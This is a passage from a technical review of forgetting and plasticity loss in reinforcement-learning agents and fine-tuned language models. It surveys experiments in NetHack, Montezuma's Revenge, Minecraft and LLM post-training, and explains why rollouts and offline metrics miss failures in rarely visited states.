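*Loss of plasticity* is a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data, which keeps the agent from gaining new skills or regaining old ones. The most direct way to distinguish it from forgetting is to retrain the agent on what it has lost and compare its progress with that of a newly initialized network. An agent that has only forgotten should learn at least as fast as the new network. The agents that repeatedly lost and relearned the SimpleCrossing puzzle had evidently kept much of their ability to learn.

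A falling score does not distinguish forgetting from plasticity loss. *AltNet* (2025) uses performance as a stand-in for plasticity, on the grounds that nobody has identified the underlying cause of plasticity loss. A drop caused by forgetting could therefore count as lost plasticity.

*MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for several agents learning together, has a more informative design because it repeats a series of ten tasks and compares learning across the repetitions. Forgetting would show up as a low score when a task returns, and loss of plasticity as slower relearning each time. With longer training, a measure of learning worsened and the number of inactive neurons rose. The loss of plasticity was notably smaller than in earlier studies, even though training ran for more than 10 billion steps.

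Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) tested the network itself in *No Representation, No Trust*. They trained PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, took checkpoints, and gave each one a fixed amount of training to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised network. The remaining error is the *capacity loss*. They also measured the *feature rank*, the number of independent directions that account for 99% of the variation in the last hidden layer. If the rank is very low, the network represents different states in almost the same way.

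The rank fell in five of the six games and in seven of eight robot setups (four tasks, each with two types of neuron). Performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the robot tasks, and the collapsed agents did not recover. In these agents, capacity loss had risen sharply, most neurons in the last hidden layer were inactive, and the network gave nearly the same action probabilities in every state.

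Collapse looks quite different from forgetting, because a collapsed agent fails even in states it meets in every episode, although its training data is full of them. Forgetting caused by missing data should leave performance in those states largely intact. The Pong agent had mastered the game and attempted a forbidden move only once in 100 episodes, so it could still tell states apart.

However, a network on its way to collapse may also forget more easily. PPO limits probability changes separately for each state in the batch. Moalla and colleagues use a toy example to show how this limit fails when the network represents each state by a single number. Suppose the numbers are 1 for state x and 2 for state y, an action has a probability of 0.5 in both, and the limit is a 10% change. Training on x can raise the action's probability in x to just under 0.55, but the same weight change raises it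 to about 0.60 in y, a 20% change. If the number for y were −2, the probability in y would fall to about 0.40.

More recent work also links forgetting and plasticity loss. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that churn worsened as the network lost plasticity and its matrix of gradient dot products lost rank. Reducing churn helped prevent this loss of rank. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* likewise attributes plasticity loss to both churn and the collapse in rank. Evidence of lost plasticity therefore doesn't rule out forgetting in the same agent.

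Runaway value estimates are another possible cause of failure, and they are easier to spot. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC agents on three simulated movement tasks with added noise. To track plasticity, they gave the network a small artificial learning problem and measured the fraction of its initial error that it removed in a fixed number of steps. A network that reduced the error from 0.8 to 0.2 would score 0.75. They also recorded the highest Q-value in the training batches, which rises sharply when value estimates run away.

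On the four-legged running task with the most observation noise, the standard agent's Q-values diverged and training never recovered. On the humanoid walking task, Q-values showed no comparable overestimation. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that keeping value estimates stable mattered more in these noisy settings than preventing gradual plasticity loss. They studied failures to learn, not relapses, but a record of Q-values would also help diagnose a relapse. If an agent's Q-values look normal and it has lost only one rarely needed skill, value divergence is an unlikely cause.

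Plasticity loss is also a more serious concern for some types of agent than for others. In *Forager* (2026), a testbed in which the task changes during training, PPO showed a severe loss of plasticity but DQN did not. A penalty that pulled PPO's weights back towards their starting values prevented the loss.

The parking experiment in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows signs of both forgetting and poorer learning of later tasks. SAC's earlier skills depended on old examples in its buffer in both task orders, which points to forgetting. But in the reversed order, the agents also reached lower success rates in diagonal and perpendicular parking than agents trained on a single task. Forgetting earlier tasks does not by itself explain why an agent learns a later one less well. The agents may have lost plasticity, or habits from the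 earlier tasks may have interfered. Comparing the agents with fresh networks on a plasticity test would help to show which.

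## Forgetting during fine-tuning of game agents and language models

Fine-tuning makes it easier to show that an agent has lost a skill it once had. The agent starts with a useful pretrained policy, so researchers can measure its old skills before and during training on a new task.

Fine-tuning can damage skills that the new task does not use. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, show that it can also destroy skills the agent needs late in the new task, when early training covers only the beginning.

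### Two ways to lose a skill before it is needed

Wołczyk and colleagues divide the states of the new task into two groups. *Close* states are easy to reach from the start, so the agent visits them often. The agent sees few *Far* states until it has learned to get through the Close ones. In a video game, Close might be the first level and Far all the later levels. A pretrained agent can lose its skill in Far states in two situations.

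- In a *state coverage gap*, the pretrained agent performs well mostly in Far states and does not know what to do in Close ones. An example is a robot arm that can pick up and place objects, but now has to open a drawer first. While it learns to open the drawer, it forgets how to handle the objects.
- In an *imperfect cloning gap*, the pretrained agent is a slightly flawed copy of an agent that can do the whole task. Its small errors add up, so it rarely gets as far as the original did. An agent that makes the right move 99% of the time, for instance, gets through 200 critical moves in a row only 13% of the time. While training corrects its errors in Close states, its behaviour in Far states gets worse.

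The group had described the general problem in an earlier workshop paper, *On The Role of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning Reinforcement Learning Models*, using examples from a grid world and simulated robots.

### A small example with one shared weight

Both gaps can occur in an environment with only two states. A single number θ between 0 and 1 determines the policy in both, which is an extreme case of shared weights. In the first state, the agent moves to the second with probability θ and earns 1 point, or stays and earns r₀. In the second state, the agent stays with probability f(θ) and earns 1 point, or goes back and earns r₁. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so earning 1 point on every step has a value of 10.

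For the state coverage gap, r₀ = 0, r₁ = −1 and f(θ) = 2|θ − 0.5|. The pretrained agent has θ = 0. It has trained only in the second state and always stays there, which is correct. The new task starts in the first state, where an agent with θ = 0 never moves. Fine-tuning changes θ in whichever direction increases the value of the first state. The table shows that value, and what it would be if the agent kept its skill in the second state (f = 1).

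| θ | Probability of staying in the second state | Value of the first state | Value if f stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.11 | 0.78 | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Fine-tuning stops at θ = 0.11, with a value of 2.22. The policy at θ = 1 is much better, but to reach it the agent would have to pass through policies worse than its current one. If it had kept its skill in the second state, every increase in θ would have raised the value, up to 10. The calculation uses exact values, so the agent gets stuck because of interference alone, not a lack of data about the second state.

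For the imperfect cloning gap, r₀ = 0.99 and r₁ = 0, so staying in the first state is almost as good as moving on. The formula for f also changes:

f(θ) = 1 − εθ/(1 − ε/2) for θ up to 1 − ε/2, and 2θ − 1 above that, with ε = 0.05

The best policy is θ = 1, with a value of 10. If a small copying error lowers θ to 0.95, however, fine-tuning does not bring it back. It lowers θ further, to 0.08, where the value is 9.93 and the agent mostly stays in the first state. (The paper's main text swaps the two formulas for f. The versions used here come from its figure captions and reproduce the reported values.)

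Wołczyk and colleagues describe this as forgetting how to move to the second state and stay there. But by their formula, the probability of staying there rises from 95.1% just after the copying error to 99.6% at the end. The agent no longer tends to go to the second state, so the example illustrates an unstable good policy better than decay in Far states.

Another toy environment, AppleRetrieval, adds a shortage of data. The agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple at distance M, then walks left to bring it home. Its only input is −c on the way out and c on the way back, and it moves right with a probability that depends on w · input + b. The experimenters pretrained it only on the way back. With a larger M, the agent rarely reached the apple early in fine-tuning, so it had little data from the way back and forgot how to walk home.

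The role of c follows from the interference formula given earlier. The gradient of w · input + b is (−c, 1) on the way out and (c, 1) on the way back, so their dot product is 1 − c². When c is small, learning to go right on the way out also makes the agent go right on the way back. When c is 1, learning in one phase has no first-order effect on the other. In experiments with M = 30, smaller values of c did lead to more forgetting and less overall success.

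### Four retention techniques

Wołczyk and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with four techniques for keeping old skills. Two of them use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one set of action probabilities, q, is from another, p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · log(p(a)/q(a))

The sum runs over all actions a. It is zero when p and q are identical, and it grows as q gives less probability to actions that are likely under p.

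- *Behavioural cloning* penalises the KL divergence between the pretrained policy and the current one on stored states from pretraining. It can therefore protect Far states that the agent does not visit.
- *Kickstarting* applies the same kind of penalty to states that the current agent visits, so it needs no stored data.
- *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) penalises changes to individual weights, with a larger penalty for weights that mattered more to the pretrained policy.
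- *Episodic memory* keeps old examples in the replay buffer permanently, so it suits only agents that learn from a buffer.

### NetHack: a copied policy that rarely leaves the first level

NetHack is a dungeon game with a new random layout each game, so an agent has to learn general skills. Wołczyk and colleagues took a network from earlier work that had learned to imitate AutoAscend, a rule-based program, from 115 billion recorded steps. Before fine-tuning, the network scored 5,218 points as the Human Monk character. It rarely left the first level, unlike AutoAscend, which makes this an imperfect cloning gap. They fine-tuned the network with a version of PPO.

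| Training | Mean score | Mean dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| From random weights | 776 | 1.06 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioural cloning | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Ordinary fine-tuning left the agent with about an eighth of its pretrained score, slightly less than the score of an agent that started from random weights. With kickstarting, the score rose from about 5,000 to over 10,000 points, double the previous best for a neural network with this character. Scores still varied widely between games, with some reaching 50,000 points and many ending at around 1,000.

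To track skills beyond the first level, the researchers let AutoAscend play until it entered level 4 or a level based on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and saved 200 games at each point. Every 25 million training steps, they had the fine-tuned agents continue from these saved games. On level 4, kickstarting and behavioural cloning gave a lasting improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, while EWC helped only temporarily.

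The agent lost its Sokoban skill under ordinary fine-tuning, as expected, because solving the puzzle earns no immediate reward. Kickstarting also preserved the skill poorly, because the agent did not reach Sokoban early in training and so received no penalty for changing its behaviour there. Behavioural cloning kept training the agent on the solution using AutoAscend's recorded games.

In full games from the normal start, however, the kickstarted agent averaged 0.04 on the Sokoban measure and every other agent scored zero. The technique that better preserved the puzzle skill therefore looked worse in full games, presumably because its agent hardly ever reached the puzzle.

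Forgetting may not fully explain the difference between ordinary fine-tuning and the other runs. Training normally included a small bonus for random behaviour, but the researchers switched it off when they used a retention technique, so the bonus may have contributed to the ordinary agent's collapse. The tests on saved games are stronger evidence of forgetting than the final scores, because they show how behaviour changed in particular parts of the game.

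### Montezuma's Revenge and a robot with four jobs

The Montezuma's Revenge experiment is a clearer case, because the researchers chose which part of the game the agent already knew. They used PPO with an exploration bonus to pretrain an agent on the game from Room 7 onwards, then fine-tuned it on the whole game from Room 1. At intervals they placed the agent in Room 7 and measured how often it collected a coin, obtained a new item or left by a different exit.

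During ordinary fine-tuning, success in Room 7 fell considerably while the agent was still learning the earlier rooms. It began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching Room 7 by itself, but never returned to its original level. With behavioural cloning or EWC, success stayed close to the pretrained agent's level throughout.

Preserving the skill also helped in the full game, where behavioural cloning led to faster learning and a higher final score than ordinary fine-tuning. EWC also sped up learning but levelled off at a lower score, possibly because protecting the old weights left the agent less room to improve. Kickstarting failed completely because it made the agent imitate the pretrained policy in early rooms where that policy had never trained.

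The researchers repeated the experiment with pretraining that began at three other rooms. Behavioural cloning reduced the early loss in all but Room 14 and improved the score in all three. Larger stores of old examples worked at least as well as smaller ones.

The same pattern appeared in a simulated robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall. A SAC agent had already mastered the last two tasks. After ordinary fine-tuning, it did no better on the whole sequence than an agent trained from scratch. With behavioural cloning, it completed all four tasks in 80% of episodes. Episodic memory came second and EWC third.

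Partial forgetting was enough to make the ordinary agent fail the wall task. After 100,000 steps, it still gave high probability to some of the correct actions, but its success rate had already dropped to zero. After 500,000 steps, those probabilities had collapsed too. When the agent later relearned the task, it found a different solution, so its earlier learning helped little. Larger networks did not prevent the forgetting, and adding more Close states made it worse.

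### Minecraft: better early steps, worse later ones

*Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (Scheller, Schraner and Vogel, 2020) describes a 2019 competition entry that had already run into the same difficulty. The agents were trained to obtain a diamond, which requires a long series of tools and materials. Rewards grow roughly exponentially along the series, from 1 point for the first item to 128 for one of the later ones. The agents first learned to imitate human players and then practised for 8 million frames with IMPALA, a policy-gradient method.

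Reinforcement learning made the agents complete early sub-tasks more often and later ones significantly less often. The total score fell because later items earn far more points. Scheller and colleagues attribute the decline in later sub-tasks to forgetting. They think most updates came from early sub-tasks and overwrote what the agents had learned from human players about later ones. The agents probably didn't lack opportunities to attempt the later sub-tasks, since they were completing the early ones more often than before.

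| Agent | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 10.3 |
| Imitation with an extra input for crafting | 16.2 |
| Fine-tuned with IMPALA | 2.9 |
| With replay | 9.6 |
| With replay and a separate value network | 15.7 |
| With both, plus CLEAR | 37.5 |
| With both, plus CLEAR and advantage clipping | 39.9 |

CLEAR draws past steps from a replay buffer and penalises the network for moving away from the action probabilities and value estimates it had when it recorded those steps. Advantage clipping ignores outcomes that were worse than expected, so they never make the agent less likely to repeat an action. Both techniques made the agents reach later rewards more often. Without CLEAR, advantage clipping raised the score to 27.1.

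Forgetting was probably not the only cause of the collapse to 2.9. The agents had no value estimates from the imitation stage, and poor estimates can discourage good actions. Giving the value network its own weights and a head start of 500,000 frames recovered much of the lost score. Each score is an average over only three training runs. Performance fell on later sub-tasks while it improved on earlier ones, and this is better evidence of forgetting than the total score.

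### Reinforcement learning and supervised training in language models

A language model is also a policy, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). After a model's initial training, developers commonly fine-tune it in one of two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to reproduce a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives a reward for each, often 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the model generates several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.

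Three papers from 2025 found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights. Each training run targeted one of three skills: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). They measured the *gain* on the target task and the average *drop* on the other tasks, which also included mathematics and two safety tests. The SFT data came from a 70-billion-weight Llama model. The table shows gains and drops in percentage points, and a negative drop means improvement.

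| Model and target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

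GRPO gained more than SFT in three of the six cases, so learning less does not fully explain its smaller drops. Lowering SFT's learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same target performance, even with more training.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) addressed this trade-off by training dozens of models with different settings and comparing the best results of each method. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion weights, on picking up a can. They measured forgetting by testing the language model on six general benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers. As performance on the new task rose, older skills stayed nearly unchanged with GRPO but deteriorated with SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

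Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to a long sequence of tasks, reported in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images and text, on seven question-answering tasks in turn. At the end, accuracy was on average 10.4 points below each task's earlier best with SFT and 2.3 points below with GRPO. On the first task, ScienceQA, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 76.1% with SFT and from 95.6% to 93.0% with GRPO.

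In a shorter sequence with a 3-billion-weight model, Lai and colleagues also tried SFT with 25% replay of old examples. Replay reduced the average loss from 4.4 to 2.8 points, while GRPO lost only 0.4 points without replay.

The learning rate in the main experiment was ten times higher for SFT than for GRPO, so the two methods differed in more than the source of their data. GRPO also learned some tasks less well, ending at 41.3% on questions about medical images, against 62.2% for SFT. GRPO may have preserved more old skills partly because it changed the model less. The comparisons by Shenfeld and colleagues across many settings make it unlikely that this explains the whole difference.

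### Does on-policy data keep the model close to its old policy?

The most developed explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on *on-policy data*, meaning answers the current model has just produced. It can only strengthen answers the model already gives with some probability, so it should find a solution close to the original policy, whereas SFT can pull the model towards answers it would almost never have given.

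Suppose a model answers a question with A half the time, B 40% of the time and C 10% of the time, and both B and C are correct. The nearest policy that is always correct keeps the ratio between B and C, giving B a probability of 80% and C 20%. Its KL divergence from the original, KL(new‖old), is 0.69. If the SFT data contain only C, the model learns to answer C every time. This policy is also always correct, but its KL divergence is 2.30.

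Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the nearest fully correct policy. They also report that the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on prompts from the *new* task, predicts forgetting on old tasks. To test this thoroughly, they trained a small network to classify digits as even or odd and measured how much it forgot about images of clothing.

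A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this small network and 71% in the language models. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained at most 58% in the small network. The theorem minimises KL(new‖old), but KL(old‖new) predicted forgetting better. In the small network, KL(new‖old) came close, at 93%.

Two interventions support the explanation more directly. In the digit task, SFT on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry task, a simplified method that trained only on the model's own correct answers retained old skills about as well as GRPO, while a method that trained on both correct and incorrect answers from other models behaved like SFT. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than whether training included incorrect ones.

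Chen and colleagues also found that on-policy data mattered most. Removing GRPO's explicit KL penalty made little difference, except in Llama models trained on IFEval. REINFORCE, an older and simpler method, forgot about as little as GRPO but usually learned less. SFT caused little or no forgetting when the model generated new training answers before each pass through the data.

Their results also reveal a weakness in the explanation. *Self-SFT* trains the model on correct answers that it generated before fine-tuning began. According to the theory, these answers come from the nearest fully correct policy, so training on them should be safe, but Self-SFT caused severe forgetting. A Llama model with 1 billion weights lost 34.6 points on other tasks after Self-SFT on MMLU, and 0.3 after GRPO. One likely reason is that repeated training on at most five saved answers per prompt pushes the model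 towards those particular answers, which can change it a lot even when the target policy is nearby.

Chen and colleagues tested the link between KL divergence and forgetting in two of their models and found a correlation of only 0.52. GRPO always had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. But in four of the six comparisons between Self-SFT and SFT, the method with the larger divergence forgot less. The overall correlation combines tasks whose KL values differ by a factor of ten or more, so it may understate the link within a single task. Even so, KL divergence separates reinforcement learning from SFT better than it ranks the two forms of SFT.

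Lai and colleagues propose a different cause. When all of GRPO's answers to a prompt receive the same reward, the prompt produces no reward-based update, so the model changes only where it has something useful to learn. This may contribute, but the other two studies' results make it unlikely to be the main cause. REINFORCE and the simplified method caused little forgetting even though they keep training on prompts that the model already answers correctly. Self-SFT skips prompts for which the model has no correct answer, but it caused a lot of forgetting.

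### States that on-policy data do not protect

The game experiments show that on-policy data alone do not prevent forgetting. The agents in NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge also trained with on-policy methods, yet ordinary fine-tuning destroyed skills they needed later. The language-model studies support the narrower claim that on-policy training usually causes less forgetting than SFT on fixed answers.

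A small average change can also hide a large change in a rare state. Suppose an agent has two possible actions in a state it reaches once in 10,000 steps, and fine-tuning reduces the probability of the correct action from 99% to 1%. The KL divergence in that state is about 4.5, but it adds only 0.00045 to the average over all steps. If the agent never reaches the state, the change adds nothing.

The language-model studies did test skills outside the fine-tuning data, and most of those skills survived. This may be partly because the models could already answer some of the new questions correctly and so needed little change. The agent in Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, had to learn several rooms it had never seen. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation with simple probability curves. Reinforcement learning preserved the old curve when the new target was nearby but began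 to forget it when the target was far away.

That simulation may also make retention look easier than it is. It gives the old and new knowledge separate curves, so training can move one without moving the other, whereas a neural network stores both in shared weights. When Chen and colleagues used a single curve for both, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than the equivalent of SFT.

The language-model experiments also differ from the game experiments in where the states come from. A fixed dataset supplies the prompts, so the language model keeps meeting the same kind of prompts however its policy changes, whereas a game agent that gets stuck on the first level stops receiving data from later levels. A language model working through a task with many steps is closer to the game agent, because its earlier actions determine which situations it meets later.

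Average results can also hide losses in language models. After the seven tasks, a model trained with the on-policy method ReMax scored 12.1 points lower than before fine-tuning on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, when it had to reason before answering, but 1.0 point higher when it did not. A model trained using GRPO without its KL penalty lost 12.4 points on POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that are not in an image, when it reasoned first, but gained 5.4 points when it did not. The runs without the penalty were also unstable in later tasks, and the researchers had to restart them from earlier checkpoints several times.

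On-policy learning may limit the average change while still letting skills in unvisited states disappear, but none of these studies fully tests both claims together. The Sokoban experiment comes closest. Kickstarting penalises divergence between the old and new policies in the states the agent visits, which is much the same quantity that Shenfeld and colleagues use to predict forgetting. It produced the best NetHack score but struggled to preserve the Sokoban skill, while behavioural cloning on examples from that level maintained the skill.

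The comparison is somewhat confounded because the kickstarting penalty started out weaker and faded during training, while the behavioural cloning penalty stayed constant. The comparison also did not include SFT. A fuller test could use a language model and a long task with a late stage that the model has already mastered but rarely reaches at first. Researchers would fine-tune separate copies of the model with reinforcement learning, with SFT, and with reinforcement learning plus stored examples from the late stage. They would measure the KL divergence in visited states and, at regular intervals, start each copy in the late stage to see whether it still had the skill.

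## Why rollouts and recorded data miss these failures

Researchers who fine-tuned an agent on Montezuma's Revenge could see it lose its skill in Room 7 because they placed it there. Normal games start in Room 1, and an agent that dies before Room 7 gets the same score whether or not it can still play that room.

### A score counts only the states the agent visits

Without discounting, the expected return of a policy π is

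J(π) = Σ d(s) · r(s)

The sum runs over all states. Here d(s) is the average number of times per episode that the agent is in state s when it follows π from a normal start, and r(s) is the average reward for what it does there. If d(s) is zero, the state adds nothing to the sum, whatever the agent would do in it. A bad action there cannot affect the other terms either, because the agent never reaches s. Two agents that differ only in such a state produce the same trajectories with the same probabilities, so they have the same average score, worst score and failure rate, and running more episodes will not distinguish them.

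When an agent stops visiting a state, that state disappears from both training and evaluation rollouts at about the same time, so rollouts provide the least evidence about the states where forgetting is most likely. The failure stays latent unless the agent's other behaviour takes it back to such a state, as happened at the edge in Adventure Seeker.

A failure in a rarely visited state is almost as well hidden. Suppose an agent averages 100 points per episode, then starts making a mistake that loses it 100 points in a state it reaches once in 10,000 episodes. Its average falls to 99.99. If episode scores have a standard deviation of 20, an average over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of 0.63, about 60 times the drop.

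### How many clean episodes rule out a rare failure

Counting failures works better than averaging scores, but it still takes many episodes. If each episode fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, an evaluator needs a clean record that would occur at most 5% of the time if the rate were p or higher:

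(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step uses ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean episodes needed | Time at one minute per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | half an hour |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 21 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | 5.7 years |

If one failure occurs during testing, the number of episodes required rises to about 4.7/p. Even after 30,000 episodes without a failure, an agent that plays a million episodes a day could fail nearly 100 times a day.

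The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent and come from the conditions the agent will meet in use. If the game has no randomness and always starts in the same position, and the agent always takes the action it ranks highest, all 30,000 episodes will be identical.

### Small errors on recorded data can compound

Recorded data can include states that the agent would never reach, so offline evaluation avoids the visitation problem if the data includes the right states. The simplest offline score is the *action-matching error*, the share of recorded states in which the policy picks a different action from the recorded one. For steering, researchers often use the average squared difference between the policy's steering angle and the recorded one.

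An average of this kind can also hide a failure in a rare state. Driving recordings are almost entirely uneventful, as Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) point out in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, so the cases that matter most for safety have little weight in the average.

The second problem is that the recording follows the expert's path whatever the policy chooses. When the policy acts for itself, a mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited, where it may make more mistakes. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the episode's length.

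Suppose a policy copies an expert over T steps, has an error rate of ε in states the expert visits, and loses one point for each wrong action. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. The chance that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If the agent acts wrongly at every step from step t on, it loses T − t + 1 points. The table adds up these losses for ε = 0.01.

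| Steps, T | Expected loss if the agent recovers at once, Tε | Expected loss if it never recovers | Bound: T²ε, but at most T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 1,000 |

With 100 steps, a policy that matches the expert 99% of the time could lose 1 point or 37, with the same offline score in both cases. The bound is higher, at 100² × 0.01 = 100 points, because ε is an average over the episode. An average of one error per 100 steps could mean that the policy always gets the first step wrong, and an agent that never recovers then loses all 100 points. According to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), Ross and Bagnell also proved that no better general bound exists for policies that only copy recorded actions.

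How much the errors compound depends on whether the agent can recover from them. DAgger, a training method from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), lets the learner act and asks the expert which action it would take in the states the learner reaches. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) summarises the gain as replacing T² with μT in the bound on the learner's extra loss, where T is the length of the episode and μ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert then takes over. If one mistake can ruin the whole episode, μ is as large as T and the gain disappears. An evaluator can likewise measure the policy's disagreement with the expert in the states the policy itself reaches, but this requires running the policy.

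### Reweighting recorded episodes

*Importance weighting* uses recorded data to estimate a policy's return instead of its agreement with an expert. Let b be the policy that produced the data and π the policy to be judged. Each recorded episode gets the weight

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_T | s_T) / b(a_T | s_T)]

The estimate is the average of w times the return. Episodes that are more likely under π than under b count for more, and those that are less likely count for less.

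Suppose a task has a single decision, where action A earns nothing and action B earns 1 point. The old policy chose B 10% of the time, and the new one would choose it 90% of the time. Each recorded B gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the estimate of the new policy's average score is 0.1 × 9 × 1 = 0.9, which is correct.

The method breaks down if the old policy never took an action that the new one takes. Suppose the records contain only A, which now earns 1 point, while B loses 100 points. A policy that chooses B 90% of the time has a true expected return of −89.9, but the estimate is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 because no recorded episode includes B. Forgetting can easily create this situation, because an earlier checkpoint that avoided a bad action leaves few or no records of it, even if the current network now prefers that action. The average weight gives some warning, since it should be close to 1 and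 here it is 0.1.

Even when the records cover every action, the weights become erratic in long episodes. If the old policy chose evenly between two actions and the new one picks one of them about 85% of the time, the second moment for one step (the average of the squared ratio) is 1.5. If the steps are independent, the second moments multiply, reaching 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300 after 20 steps. The average weight is then still 1, but its standard deviation is about 58. A handful of episodes dominate the estimate, and 10,000 recorded episodes are about as informative as three episodes from the new policy. After 50 steps, the second moment exceeds 600 million.

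A DQN that always takes its preferred action is particularly hard to evaluate this way, because any recorded episode that departs from its choices even once has a weight of zero. If the old policy had a 90% chance of taking the same action at each of 100 steps, only about one recorded episode in 38,000 would count. Aich and colleagues note that such methods have high variance in complex settings and that researchers have yet to adapt them to realistic driving simulators.

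### Same data, worse player

Besides splitting a trained agent into two copies, Ostrovski and colleagues ran a simpler experiment with two DoubleDQN agents that started with different random weights. One, the active agent, played, and both trained on its data, in identical batches and in the same order. The other, the passive agent, played only during tests. They took the idea from a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals saw the same things but only one controlled where they moved. Only that animal developed adequate vision.

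Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were good enough for the active agent. The two networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent usually took, but their values for other actions differed more. After 100 million steps, their highest-valued actions differed in more than 75% of the states in the data, on average. Policy churn shows that many such differences are harmless, so the passive agent's low scores are better evidence of damage. The passive agent did relatively better when the active agent took more random actions, which added more of the less usual actions to the data. Extra training on the same data worsened the passive agent's performance.

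Ostrovski and colleagues report that, in the version with two copies, when the passive copy trained on observed returns, its prediction error on the recorded data fell as intended while its play collapsed. An evaluator who looked only at the error would have seen steady progress, because the actions the copy misjudged were too rare in the data to affect the average much.

### Prediction error and actual driving

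Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, directly compared offline error with driving performance. They trained 45 networks to steer a car in CARLA, a driving simulator, by copying an automated expert. They measured each network's steering error on recorded drives, then had it attempt 25 trips in a town and weather it had not seen. The table shows how strongly offline error correlated with the share of trips completed, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

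| Offline measure | Recorded views | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error | Front camera, with disturbed steering | 0.54 |
| Squared error | Three cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Relative error above a threshold | Front camera | 0.64 |
| Wrong choice of left, straight or right | Front camera | 0.65 |

The two extra cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, so they showed roughly what the car would see if it had turned away from the expert's path. Disturbing the expert's steering produced examples of recovery. Both changes made the offline test more informative, as expected if ordinary recordings omit the states where bad drivers end up.

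Models with similar squared errors can drive very differently. Two models had the same squared error of 0.0066 in the new town, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. In another pair with similar errors, one model crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. When the researchers varied one design choice at a time, the model with the lowest squared error was the best driver in 6 of 12 cases, and the model with the lowest thresholded relative error was the best driver in 10.

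The correlations include only the better half of the models on each offline measure, and narrowing the range this way tends to weaken a correlation. The test was also easier than real driving because the expert controlled the throttle and brakes.

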